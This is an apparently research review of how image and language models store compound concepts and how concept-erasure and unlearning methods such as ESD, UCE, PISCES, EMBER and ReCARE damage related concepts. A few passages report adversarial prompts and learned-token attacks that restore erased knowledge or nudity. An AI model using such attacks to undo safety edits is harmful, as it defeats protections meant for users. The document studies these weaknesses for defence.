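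The mistakes of current models suggest that this step often goes wrong. In examples from *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (2026), FLUX.1-dev made the wine purple when asked for a purple wine glass, and drew a porcelain horse when asked for a vase to the right of a horse. These examples were selected to show the advantages of the paper's own model, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. But *CoBind* (2026) also reports that even high-quality models remain unreliable at matching colours, shapes and textures to the right objects.

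The choice of text encoder also affects how well an image model links an attribute to its object. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) argues that CLIP represents this link poorly, because its training compares whole captions with whole images. A large language model such as Gemma, which the image model Sana uses as its encoder, can represent the link within a phrase.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of additive storage in a newer model, in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They collected about 1,500 prompt embeddings from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct them. They chose the concepts in advance, such as "blond hair", "blue eyes" and "gun", whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder finds its own features. Each concept has to contribute the same vector to every prompt that contains it,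 so the method succeeds only if the embeddings are close to sums of these vectors.

They then changed brown hair to blond in scenes for which the autoencoder's training set had no blond character with blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair changed correctly in all of them. This is stronger evidence than Conceptor's, because the sums predicted embeddings that the autoencoder had not seen.

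El Harzli and colleagues warn that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture. The example prompts also use fixed wording, with the hair colour always in the same position, so replacing that one word could look like addition even if the encoder handles freely worded prompts differently. The autoencoder was not trained on the combination of blond hair and blue eyes, but Stable Diffusion almost certainly was.

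If "nude person" behaves like "green dog", an editor could remove "nude" at the text encoder and leave "person" largely intact. This would not work for prompts that produce nude images without mentioning nudity. For those, the editor would have to find the modifier inside the image transformer, which the experiments on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 did not examine, since they stop at the encoder's output.

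## Compound concepts inside language models

Researchers often look for separate concepts inside a language model with a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the "blue square" problem described earlier. The concepts they find depend partly on how they build the autoencoder, so it also helps to study how models reason about new combinations and what else disappears when someone removes a concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

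A language model represents each token as a vector that changes from layer to layer. In GPT-2 small, the main model in Leask and colleagues' study, the vector has 768 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

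The first line, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each remaining strength by the feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce a loss with two main terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

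The first term favours an accurate copy of the vector, and the second favours a short description. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2, in which an average of 35 to 44 features were active at a time. Researchers work out what each feature means only after training, by reading the texts that activate it.

The sparsity penalty explains the "blue square" problem. If it adds λ to the loss for each active feature, separate "blue" and "square" features add 2λ, while a single "blue square" feature adds only λ. Training therefore favours the compound feature when the dictionary has room for it. A researcher who finds that feature could conclude that the model stores blue squares whole, even though a smaller dictionary could suggest the opposite about the same model.

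Small dictionaries can also miss concepts altogether. Leask and colleagues moved features from a dictionary of 1,536 features into one of 768. The 657 features that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve its copy of the vector, so they carried information it lacked. Failing to find a feature for a compound is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

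### Splitting Albert Einstein

The second autoencoder that split Leask and colleagues' Einstein feature learned from the 49,152 feature directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had only 2,304 features, so it could not learn every direction separately and had to find parts that many of them share. It used about four parts, on average, to approximate each original feature. Some of the results were:

| Original feature | Parts |
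|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Some of these parts concern meaning and others only spelling. Because the first letter of "rugby" is not part of its meaning, the list resembles Conceptor's "twisted gecko" more than a base concept with modifiers. The parts still help identify the original feature. When Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and five possible originals, it chose the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

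The parts also closely resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder with a dictionary of similar size. This suggests that the large dictionary had merged features that a smaller one keeps apart, as in the "blue square" example. But the parts left about 45% of the variation unexplained. Some of this may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists, and some may be error from using so few parts.

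### Training for more atomic features

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to make features more atomic, meaning harder to break down into other features. The method trains both autoencoders in alternation. The second learns to rebuild the first one's feature directions, and the first one's loss includes a penalty for every direction that is easy to rebuild:

penalty = exp(−‖w − ŵ‖² / s²)

Here w is a feature's direction, ŵ is the second autoencoder's copy of it, and s² sets how close a copy must be to count. The penalty is 1 for a perfect copy and near 0 for a poor one.

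Levinson tried nine settings on GPT-2 large, with a dictionary of 20,480 features. The best setting reduced the average tendency of features to be active on the same tokens by 7.5%. In a separate check, a language model read a description of each feature and tried to tell real examples of it from altered ones. The average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248 (7.6%). The squared error of the reconstructed activations rose by 9.3%. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions made its text predictions 3.1% worse, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary autoencoder.

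These gains are small, and only 51.6% of the features scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary autoencoder. The best examples are words with several uses. The ordinary autoencoder had one feature for "too", while the new one separated "too hot" from "me too". However, the original feature scored 0.727 and the two new ones scored 0.681 and 0.174, so splitting the feature did not make it easier to describe. A trial on the larger Gemma 2 9B raised the description score by 8.6%, but Levinson calls this result tentative because training had not fully converged.

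Separating two senses of "too" also differs from separating a base from its modifier. Levinson accepts that a single feature for Einstein may be a good use of the dictionary. Setting the penalty too high made features overlap more and greatly increased the copying error. The researcher still has to choose how finely to divide concepts, and the penalty does not show how finely the language model divides them.

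### Properties that appear and disappear in combination

Psychologists studied compounds by asking which properties they gain and lose, and researchers can ask language models the same questions. In *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 12,315 examples, each with a phrase, a property and the property's origin. An apple on a toothpick is unstable, although neither apples nor toothpicks typically are, so "unstable" is an emergent property. A rotten apple is no longer crisp, so the phrase cancels "crisp". Most of the phrases combine words that rarely occur together, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers.

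To score an answer, GPT-4o rated how strongly the property applies to the base, the modifier and the whole phrase. These ratings agreed well with people's, with a correlation of 0.85. The emergence score is:

emergence = rating for the phrase − the higher of the ratings for its two parts

A negative result counts as zero. The cancellation score reverses the subtraction. With simple prompts and scores out of 100, the results included:

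| Task | GPT-4o | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an emergent property of a phrase | 40.8 | 43.5 | 49.2 |
| Name a property that a phrase cancels | 55.5 | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Invent a phrase with a given emergent property | 20.4 | 32.6 | 38.0 |

The models often failed by choosing a property that one part already had, such as "delicious" for the apple on a toothpick. People's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. One to three students answered each set of questions, and Song and colleagues reported the students' best result. When they took the best of five attempts by GPT-4o, it scored 57.8, 72.4 and 38.9, higher than the students on all three tasks. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may also do better.

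GPT-4o correctly judged whether a phrase had a property in 82.6% of cases, but identified where the property came from in only 56.4%, compared with 81% for people. Its most common mistake was to call a property emergent when it came from one of the parts, which it did for 60% of such properties. A model can therefore have the right facts about a compound without being able to report which part they came from, so asking it is a poor way to find out how it stores the compound.

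Song and colleagues also had GPT-4o gather related ideas from a database of general knowledge before answering. This raised its cancellation score from 55.5 to 63.3 and its emergence score from 40.8 to 45.8. In Jönsson and Hampton's account, people likewise combine concepts by drawing on knowledge that neither prototype contains.

### Is a fake watch still a watch?

Privative adjectives such as "fake" fit the base-plus-modifier pattern worst, because they can take a thing out of its base category. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) used these adjectives to test whether language models can interpret combinations the models have never seen. They had people's answers to questions like "Is a fake watch still a watch?" for 798 adjective-noun pairs. Of these, 180 never occur in a large collection of web text, which they used in place of the models'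 undisclosed training data.

People's answers show that the adjective alone does not determine whether a thing still belongs to the noun's category. A fake watch is usually still a watch, but a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill. The situation can matter too, since a fake crowd of paid actors is arguably a crowd, while a crowd of painted dummies is not. Even "homemade", which normally leaves a thing in its category, does not do so for a homemade cat.

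When a short passage made the intended answer clear, the best models did about as well as people. Nearly all the models were as accurate on unseen pairs as on common ones. This is good evidence that they work out the answers instead of remembering them, although the passages covered only 28 pairs, six of them unseen. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the models combine meanings as linguists describe or use a shortcut. The larger models did better than the one shortcut they tested, which predicted each answer from people's ratings of similar pairs.

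People often disagree without a passage, so the researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's. The models matched people on at most 75% of the pairs. The best model, Llama 3 70B, came much closer to people's answers for adjectives like "useful" than for adjectives like "fake". It could usually tell that a useful watch is a watch, but was worse at predicting how much people would disagree about whether a fake watch is a watch.

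### Unlearning Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made an early attempt to remove a fictional world from a language model, Llama 2 7B. They considered replacing the vector for "Harry" with one for a generic name, but a user could get around this by swapping the names in the prompt. They aimed instead to remove the link between "Harry Potter" and concepts such as "magic" and "Hogwarts". In the terms used for image models, this would erase the link between the parts while keeping the parts themselves.

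They made a list of about 1,500 names and expressions from the Harry Potter books, each with a generic replacement. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", for example, and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They ran the original model on passages with these replacements and recorded its predictions for each next token. They then trained the model to make the same predictions for the original passages, so that it would continue a sentence about Harry as if it were about an ordinary boy called Jon.

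They combined the replacements with another technique, which did too little on its own. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and subtracted whatever the extra training had strengthened:

generic score = original score − α × max(0, score after extra training − original score)

Each score measures how strongly the model favours a particular next token. The subtraction resembles the one ESD uses on image models. The replacements alone could reduce the model's familiarity with the books just as much, but they lowered its scores on general benchmarks more.

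The process took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 to train Llama 2 7B. The model's score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and none of its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by more than 2.6 percentage points. Afterwards, it completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". But the benchmarks did not test knowledge of related subjects, such as other fantasy novels.

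Eldan and Russinovich found some leaks themselves. Asked for famous fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts, but attributed it to an invented series called "Harry Hex". They published the model so that others could look for more leaks. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes harder tests, including prompts that tell the model it knows everything about the books. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) shows that adversarial inputs could make the model name Ron and Hermione as Harry's best friends again. The training had apparently suppressed at least some of this knowledge without deleting it.

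### Erasing concepts from the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to remove a concept from the weights more directly, with a method called PISCES. It edits a part of each layer called the MLP, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

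The weights a depend on the text, while the vectors v are part of the trained model. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to break each vector v into features. It then looks for features that promote words related to the target, such as "Hogwarts", and a person checks the selection. PISCES sets these features to negative values in the vectors that contain them most strongly, then rebuilds those vectors and puts them back in the model.

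Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two models, one at a time. They asked questions about the target and about related topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter. They then retrained the edited models on text about the target, from which they had removed the answers to the test questions. If the score recovered anyway, the model had probably kept the knowledge. RMU and ELM are earlier methods that fine-tune the model. The results are percentages of each model's original score:

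| Model and method | Target | Related topics | Target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU removed about the same amount and did about the same damage. PISCES was clearly better only after retraining, and even then the model regained most of what it had lost.

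PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having a feature that fits the target. It worked best for targets with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, which lacked one. A feature for sports in general did not count as a good match for baseball. The way a dictionary divides up concepts therefore limits what PISCES can remove, just as it made "blue square" hard to interpret.

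A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), contrasts PISCES with methods that mainly suppress unwanted output. Two of the developers of PISCES had already described it differently in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026). That paper left PISCES out of its main comparison because the method targets open-ended answers and did poorly on multiple-choice questions. A model that can no longer state a fact may still select it from a list of options.

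Models store knowledge in the token embeddings used before the first layer as well as in the MLP, and Suslik and colleagues suspected that this is another reason erasure fails. Their method, EMBER, writes each token's embedding as a sum of features shared with other tokens, plus a remainder, and then subtracts only the features related to the target. To erase Harry Potter, for example, it removes the Potter features from the embedding of "Harry" and keeps the rest.

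Researchers added EMBER to existing methods and tested it on 18 targets, including the Second World War and cannabis. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions. CRISP is a fine-tuning method that suppresses features found by a sparse autoencoder.

| Model and method | Target, multiple choice | Related topics, multiple choice | Related topics, free answers | Target after retraining |
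|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unedited | 73.3 | 89.2 | 81.9 | – |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 41.9 | 55 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 82.0 | 69.1 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 84.4 | 92.4 | 79.3 | – |
| RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 44.9 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 81.6 | 56.4 | 47 |

EMBER reduced the damage to related topics and made the target harder to relearn. But even with EMBER, RMU reduced Llama's correct free-form answers on related topics by more than a quarter. RMU also did much more damage in Suslik and colleagues' tests than in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Suslik and colleagues chose RMU's settings using multiple-choice questions, which require stronger erasure.

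The edits changed at most 0.14% of the tokens in a model's vocabulary. To check that the direction of the change mattered, Suslik and colleagues altered the same tokens in cruder ways. EMBER on its own reduced Llama's accuracy on the target to 45.8%, while random noise left it at 76.9% and replacing the embeddings with an average embedding left it at 69.6%. This supports the view that the embedding table stores concepts in some additive form, since subtracting one component removes much more of the concept than a random change does.

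This works in some cases but not others. With Harry Potter erased, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry but could not name the main character of *Harry Potter*. With Valentine's Day erased, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose. But when asked to define romance, it described a style of music, and when asked for a romantic film, it produced a repetitive loop. "Romantic" modifies many phrases unrelated to Valentine's Day, so removing its link to the holiday damaged those uses too.

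### Agreement with the image results

Language models and image models can both interpret combinations missing from their training data. Ross and colleagues' language models judged unseen adjective-noun pairs about as well as common ones, and Okawa and colleagues' image models drew small blue triangles without having seen any. With familiar names, the vectors for one or a few tokens can carry information about the whole name. FLUX can draw the Golden Gate Bridge from the vector for "Gate" alone, and a language model stores part of what it has learned about Harry Potter in the embeddings of a few tokens.

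Sums also leave roughly half of the variation unexplained, both in GPT-2's features and in the image encoders that Uselis and colleagues tested. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity may be a coincidence.

Erasure has similar weaknesses in image and language models. ESD and UCE seemed to remove concepts from image models until Lu and colleagues probed the models in other ways, and language models regained much of their lost knowledge after retraining on text that did not contain the answers. The amount of damage is harder to compare, because image researchers count recognisable pictures while language researchers count correct answers.

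The erasure experiments on language models removed whole topics, such as golf or Harry Potter. None removed a compound like "nude person" and then tested its base and modifier separately. They are therefore better evidence about whether erased knowledge returns than about whether an edit can remove a modifier and keep its base.

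## Collateral damage: what erasing a concept does to its base and relatives

Removing one concept from a model usually damages others, and the pattern of damage is indirect evidence of how the model stores concepts. If it stores compound concepts as sums of their parts, removing one should damage concepts that share a part with it and leave unrelated concepts intact.

When the target is "red car", the concepts most at risk are its base ("car"), other uses of its modifier ("red bus"), more specific versions of the target ("small red car"), and its siblings, meaning other versions of the same base ("blue car"). The projections described earlier give a rough prediction for each. The table shows how much of each concept vector's length an edit would leave if the vectors for "red", "blue", "small", "car" and "bus" were all the same length and at right angles to one another.

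| Concept | Whole compound removed | Modifier removed |
|---|---|---|
| Car (base) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Red bus (modifier elsewhere) | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Small red car (more specific) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Blue car (sibling) | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Elephant (unrelated) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing the whole compound "red car" from "small red car" leaves only "small", so the car should vanish. Removing only the modifier "red" leaves a bus and a small car of no particular colour. Real concepts overlap and real edits are not exact projections, so the ranking of these figures is more useful than their exact values.

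### Objects with a size, a colour and a material

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) builds the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark from 79 everyday objects. Each object appears alone and with a size, a colour, a material or any combination of these, as in "a small red wooden car". With three options for each attribute, this gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

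They tested six erasure methods, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and made four images per prompt. Besides UCE and ESD, the methods were RECE and MACE, which also edit cross-attention layers, SPM, which adds small trainable adapters, and AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder to resist hostile prompts. CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures then checked what each image contained. The four gave similar results, and CLIP's were:

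| Method | Target and its variants recognised | Other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |

The damage was worse for concepts that resembled the target. When the target was "cup", for example, recognition of wine glasses fell from 91% to 41–47% for the four methods in that comparison. Additive storage predicts this pattern, but so does any account in which similar concepts have similar vectors.

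Additive storage does not predict the size of the average loss. Most of the other 78 objects share no obvious part with the target, yet accuracy on the concepts to be kept fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. The edits themselves are a more likely cause, since some, such as ESD, do nothing to protect other concepts.

The individual examples are also mixed. Erasing "red car" harmed "red bus", erasing "blue couch" stopped the models from drawing a blue chair, and erasing "green broccoli" stopped them from drawing a green handbag. Each damaged concept shares the erased concept's modifier, as addition predicts. But erasing "large bed" also stopped the models from drawing a red clock, which shares neither part. Saha and colleagues chose these pictures as illustrations, so the pictures do not show how often each kind of damage occurs. A better test would be to erase "red car" and then compare the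 damage to many red objects with the damage to many objects of other colours.

### Specific versions that survive

If the vector for "red bird" is the sum of "red" and "bird", removing "bird" should remove red birds too. In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, all the methods erased "a bird", but the models still drew a red bird. After "cup" was erased, the plain word produced a cup less than 10% of the time, while the average for targets and all their variants was 23 to 34%. Erased objects appeared more often as the prompt moved further from the exact target, for example through added attributes.

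This result is a problem for the simplest form of additive storage, at least for UCE. UCE's new matrix transforms each part of a sum separately and adds the results, so if it turns "bird" into something harmless, it should do the same to the "bird" part of "red bird". However, the encoder's vector for "bird" may change next to "red" in a way plain addition doesn't capture. Information about the bird may also reach the image through other words' vectors.

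Erasing the 63 variants of an object one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. After simultaneous erasure, the models still generated couches and teddy bears.

Erasing a broader category was even easier to get around. Saha and colleagues erased words such as "vehicle" and "food", then asked for cars and pizzas. For seven of the eleven categories, CLIP still recognised the category in more than 80% of images, whichever erasure method was used. For vehicles, the figure was 92 to 95%, compared with 96% before the edit. CLIP recognised kitchen and indoor items least often, in 57 to 66% of images.

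One explanation is that the model does not build "car" from a general "vehicle" concept plus some details. Another is that it does, but the edits changed only its response to the word "vehicle". The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because none of the methods located and removed a shared vehicle feature.

### Attributes that move to another object

When the target disappears from a picture, its modifier may attach to something else. Saha and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant" after erasing "couch". The attribute appeared on the second object in 35% of images from the unedited model and in 52 to 61% after the edits. In one example, the model's attention for the word "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

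The results varied by attribute for the four methods with a breakdown:

| Attribute | Leaked before editing | Leaked after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 55% | 67–76% |
| Colour | 20% | 46–50% |
| Material | 30% | 40–60% |

The colour results are better evidence of leakage than the size results. Size leaked most often overall, but colour had the more consistent large increase. Size is also hard to judge from a picture of a donut alone, and the donut may fill more of the frame just because the couch beside it is gone.

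Additive storage explains leakage better than it explains surviving red birds. A plain sum does not record which object is blue, so once the couch is gone, the plant is the only thing left to colour. But a model that does record which object is blue could also turn the plant blue if the edit removes the couch and leaves the colour behind.

### Siblings, lookalikes and linked pairs

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested closer relatives in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, using a benchmark called EraseBench. Its more than 100 concepts cover four relations: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), pairs often mentioned together (sun and moon), and "subset-superset". The main example of the last relation is erasing "goldfish" and testing "guppy" and "koi". All three are kinds of fish, so they are siblings in this report's terms.

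They used five methods on Stable Diffusion, including Receler, which trains small added modules against adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of images in which CLIP recognised the requested concept. The first column covers erased objects, and the others cover concepts the model should have kept.

| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
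| Unedited | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

The linked pairs, such as sun and moon, are the most informative because neither concept is a version of the other and they share no obvious modifier. Their vectors may overlap because the words and pictures often occur together. Erasing a concept can therefore damage a relative through association alone, which also matters for "nude" and "person".

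UCE appears to do much less damage in Amara and colleagues' tests than in Saha and colleagues'. It lost about 2 points on similar objects in the former and 25 on other concepts in general in the latter, although similar objects should be harder to preserve. Amara and colleagues left out concepts that the original model drew poorly, while Saha and colleagues' benchmark includes odd requests such as a small red wooden cat. Neither difference clearly explains the gap, so the exact size of the damage is uncertain.

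Recognition scores can also miss damage. Eleven people each compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived. They preferred the unedited model's pictures for quality and found fewer distortions in them, even when the edited model used UCE. For artists and characters, the detectors also add error. Moon and colleagues' detectors correctly identified characters and styles in only 76 to 85% of test images.

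One remedy is to add the target's relatives to the list of concepts to keep. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added relatives such as tigers and panthers to this list, the pictures of those animals improved, but some distortion remained. Cats also gradually reappeared as the list grew. Shared parts would explain this well, since protecting a tiger's whiskers and fur also protects part of a cat.

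### Protecting the nearest relatives

*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) studies siblings that are harder to tell apart. If the target is a golf ball, the model should still draw tennis balls, baseballs and ping-pong balls. The paper's method, FADE, finds the relatives automatically by generating pictures of each candidate concept, averaging their image features, and keeping the five concepts whose averages are most similar to the target's.

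FADE then trains a small set of added weights with three loss terms. The first pushes the model's predictions for the target away from their original values and keeps them closer to its predictions for the target's relatives. The second moves the target predictions towards a neutral output, and the third penalises changes to the predictions for the relatives.

Thakral and colleagues erased three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds, one at a time. The averages over the nine targets were:

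| Method | Target erased | Five nearest relatives recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Receler | 100% | 2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 92% | 2% |
| ESD | 100% | 21% |
| UCE | 99% | 45% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 63% | 69% |
| SPM | 70% | 78% |
| FADE | nearly 100% | 93% |

All seven methods edited the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet recognition of the relatives afterwards ranged from 2 to 93%. The way the model stores spaniels cannot explain that range, so much of the damage must come from the editing method. When the target was the Welsh springer spaniel, for example, FADE still erased the breed completely without the loss term that moves the target towards a neutral output, but recognition of its relatives fell from 93 to 76%.

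The 93% is probably too favourable, because FADE was tested on the same relatives it was trained to protect. But it also did well on unrelated objects. After FADE erased golf balls, a classifier recognised 85% of other objects, compared with 86% for the unedited model and 62% for ESD.

Thakral and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge the pictures. They combined erasure and retention into one score out of 100, using the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. FADE scored 95 to 99 with classifiers but 59 with people, who gave SPM 49 and ESD 38. FADE still ranked first, but by a much smaller margin. Its lower score with people may be partly because similar breeds are hard to tell apart, even though the participants saw real examples first.

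In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) explain geometrically why editing methods differ. Some methods remove everything along the target's direction, including visual structure the target shares with other concepts. Upman and colleagues instead adjust the direction using a small set of concepts to keep. They report competitive erasure with less damage to other concepts, which suggests that the target's direction mixes its distinctive features with shared ones.

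### Nudity and "person"

The benchmarks described so far provide little evidence about the central example of this report. Saha and colleagues left "person" out of their 79 objects. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) also left it out of *EMMA*, a benchmark of 206 concepts. They wanted to avoid treating people as objects, and noted that pictures of things like backpacks often include people, which makes it hard to test whether "person" is gone.

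Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the base directly in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*. They use the term CARE for harmless concepts that tend to appear with the target and should survive its removal, such as "person" for nudity, "stars" for Van Gogh, and "freshwater" for the tench, a fish.

To calculate the CARE score for "person", they generate pictures from prompts such as "a person depicted in solemn simple portrait". CLIP then compares each picture with the word "person" and 80 names of unrelated objects:

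CARE score = pictures that match "person" best ÷ all pictures

The table shows this score next to the share of pictures with nudity, first with ordinary prompts that tend to produce nudity and then under an attack. The attack learns an invented word from nude pictures and adds it to the prompt.

| Method | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, under attack | CARE score for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
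| Unedited | 35.2% | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| SPM | 14.1% | 38.4% | 0.96 |
| MACE | 0% | 61.8% | 0.95 |
| ESD | 3.2% | 53.4% | 0.89 |
| UCE | 2.3% | 44.6% | 0.83 |
| AGE | 0.2% | 27.3% | 0.79 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.6% | 65.5% | 0.36 |
| STEREO | 0% | 19.6% | 0.11 |
| ReCARE | 0% | 11.1% | 0.94 |

Most methods preserved the base fairly well. AdvUnlearn and STEREO failed severely, and both train the model against inputs designed to bring nudity back. Those inputs produce pictures of people, so this training may also suppress features that nude and clothed people share. Human judges could often still find a figure in STEREO's images, but it was degraded and barely recognisable.

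The milder results are compatible with additive storage. The edits targeted the modifier, "nudity", which should do little harm to the base if the two overlap only slightly. But the scores range from 0.11 to 0.96 for edits to the same original model, so, as with the dog breeds, they are mainly evidence about the methods. The test is also easy to pass, because CLIP only has to rank "person" above words like "toaster". A change in the person's face or posture would not necessarily lower the score.

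Wei and colleagues found that edited models were more likely than the original to generate male and white people, though the size of the shift varied between methods. An edit can therefore change what the model generates by default for "person" even when the concept remains recognisable.

The CARE score also depends on the choice of classifier. It had a correlation of 0.905 with human counts across the methods and concepts that people checked. But when Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model called SigLIP, AdvUnlearn's score rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest in the comparison and well above the unedited model's 0.47. AdvUnlearn's rank therefore differed between the two classifiers, although Kim and colleagues describe the ranking as consistent. The human counts make CLIP's version more credible here.

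Detecting nudity seems more dependable. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five people labelled 2,000 images for each of ten methods, and their labels showed the same pattern as the automatic detector. But *Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) reports that NudeNet, a widely used detector, flagged exposed body parts in images that did not contain them.

### How ReCARE protects the base

ReCARE, Kim and colleagues' remedy, starts by finding out what appears alongside the target. For nudity, it works as follows:

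1. Generate 500 pictures of a nude person and find the 50 words that best match each one, according to CLIP. Keep the 100 most frequent words.
2. Sort the words into six groups. Discard the group closest to "nudity", which includes words like "naked", and the group furthest from it, which is probably irrelevant.
3. Remove any remaining words that are still too close to the target, such as "stripped".
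4. Train the model to remove nudity while keeping its original response to the remaining words.

The final list includes "person", "woman", "figure" and "posture". ReCARE measures closeness using the part of each word's vector at right angles to the target's vector, so it relies on roughly the same geometry as additive storage. Removing the filtering made both results worse, lowering the CARE score from 0.94 to 0.88 and raising the attack's success rate from 11% to 27%. As with FADE, however, the tested concept was on the list of things to protect.

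A smaller experiment casts doubt on the idea that the model stores a base concept as one fixed vector. Kim and colleagues changed which words STEREO protected, then used an object detector to look for people in images generated from the prompt "a person". The detection rate was 64% when STEREO protected the word "person" and 92% when it protected "figure". If the base were one fixed vector, protecting it directly should work at least as well as protecting a near-synonym. The difference may come from details of the training, but it shows that the result is sensitive to wording.

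### Losing the links between objects

Nudity removal can also affect pictures that contain no people. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods and prompted the resulting models for scenes such as a green banana and a brown dog. They also rewrote prompts to take out the nudity, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man", which tests the base concept. The scores in the table, except those for nudity removal, run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

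| Method | Nudity removed | Match to rewritten prompt | Right colour on each object | Both of two objects drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 0.273 | 0.357 | 0.351 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.268 | 0.351 | 0.268 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.233 | 0.351 | 0.343 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.248 | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.173 | 0.263 | 0.242 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.097 | 0.171 | 0.199 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.070 | 0.121 | 0.035 |
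| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Counting followed a similar pattern. The unedited model scored 0.449, UCE 0.430, ESD 0.405 and AdvUnlearn 0.225. EraseDiff scored 0.043, but it had lost almost all ability to follow prompts, so its low score is little evidence of a specific problem with counting.

The results for spatial relations are weaker evidence than they look. Averaged over the methods, the scores on two benchmarks fell by 41% and 33%. But on the second benchmark, the unedited model placed objects correctly only 3.3% of the time, so a fall to 2% counts as a loss of almost 40%. Some scores also rose for no obvious reason, such as RECE's score for matching shapes to objects, which went up by 18.5% after an edit meant to remove nudity. Changes of this size may therefore be partly noise.

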